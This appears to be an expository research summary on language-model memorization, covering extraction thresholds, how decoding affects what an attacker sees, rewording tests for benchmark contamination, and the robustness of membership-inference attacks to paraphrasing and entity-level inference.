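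Language models can still reproduce strongly memorized passages after other changes to the prompt. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed a related or unrelated document before each of 50,000 web passages and measured the probability that three language models gave to the next 32 tokens. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was above e^(−16), an average of about 0.61 per token.

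Many extractable passages stayed above this threshold with either document in front, and more did so when the model also received more of the original passage. Most passages that crossed the threshold were already close to it. They usually fell below it, but some became extractable. How strongly the model memorized a member and how much of the original passage it receives therefore both affect whether the member resists a change.

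An attacker who receives only text might see much less than Satvaty and colleagues, who used probabilities. A passage exactly at the threshold would appear in full only about once in 9 million random samples. But if each token in the passage had a probability of 0.61, a model that always chose the most probable token would reproduce it every time. How the service chooses tokens can therefore determine whether the attacker sees any recall.

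Rewording can also test whether a model has memorized a benchmark. If the model does much better on the published questions than on reworded versions of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the exact wording. But accuracy may drop only because the new wording is harder. To check for this, one can also reword questions the model can't have trained on and compare the two drops. A model that learned the answers more generally could pass the test despite having trained on the questions.

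He et al. ran a related check by testing membership attacks on paraphrased WikiMIA texts. The AUCs of PETAL and five attacks that use probabilities changed by no more than about 0.01. He et al. attribute PETAL's stability to its use of meaning instead of exact words. But a plain loss threshold did just as well on the paraphrases, so the attacks may have been detecting the texts' subjects or dates, which paraphrasing preserves.

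In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang test whether a model trained on information about a particular person or organization, without needing the exact wording of that information. They ask the model several questions based on a few known facts, measure the similarities among its answers, and give those similarities to a classifier trained on labelled cases. The AUC was as high as 0.97 for people, but all the methods they tested did worse for organizations. A positive result would not identify any particular document in the training data. Their theoretical argument also assumes that a model never produces correct new facts about someone absent from its training data, but a real model could guess some from a name or an occupation.
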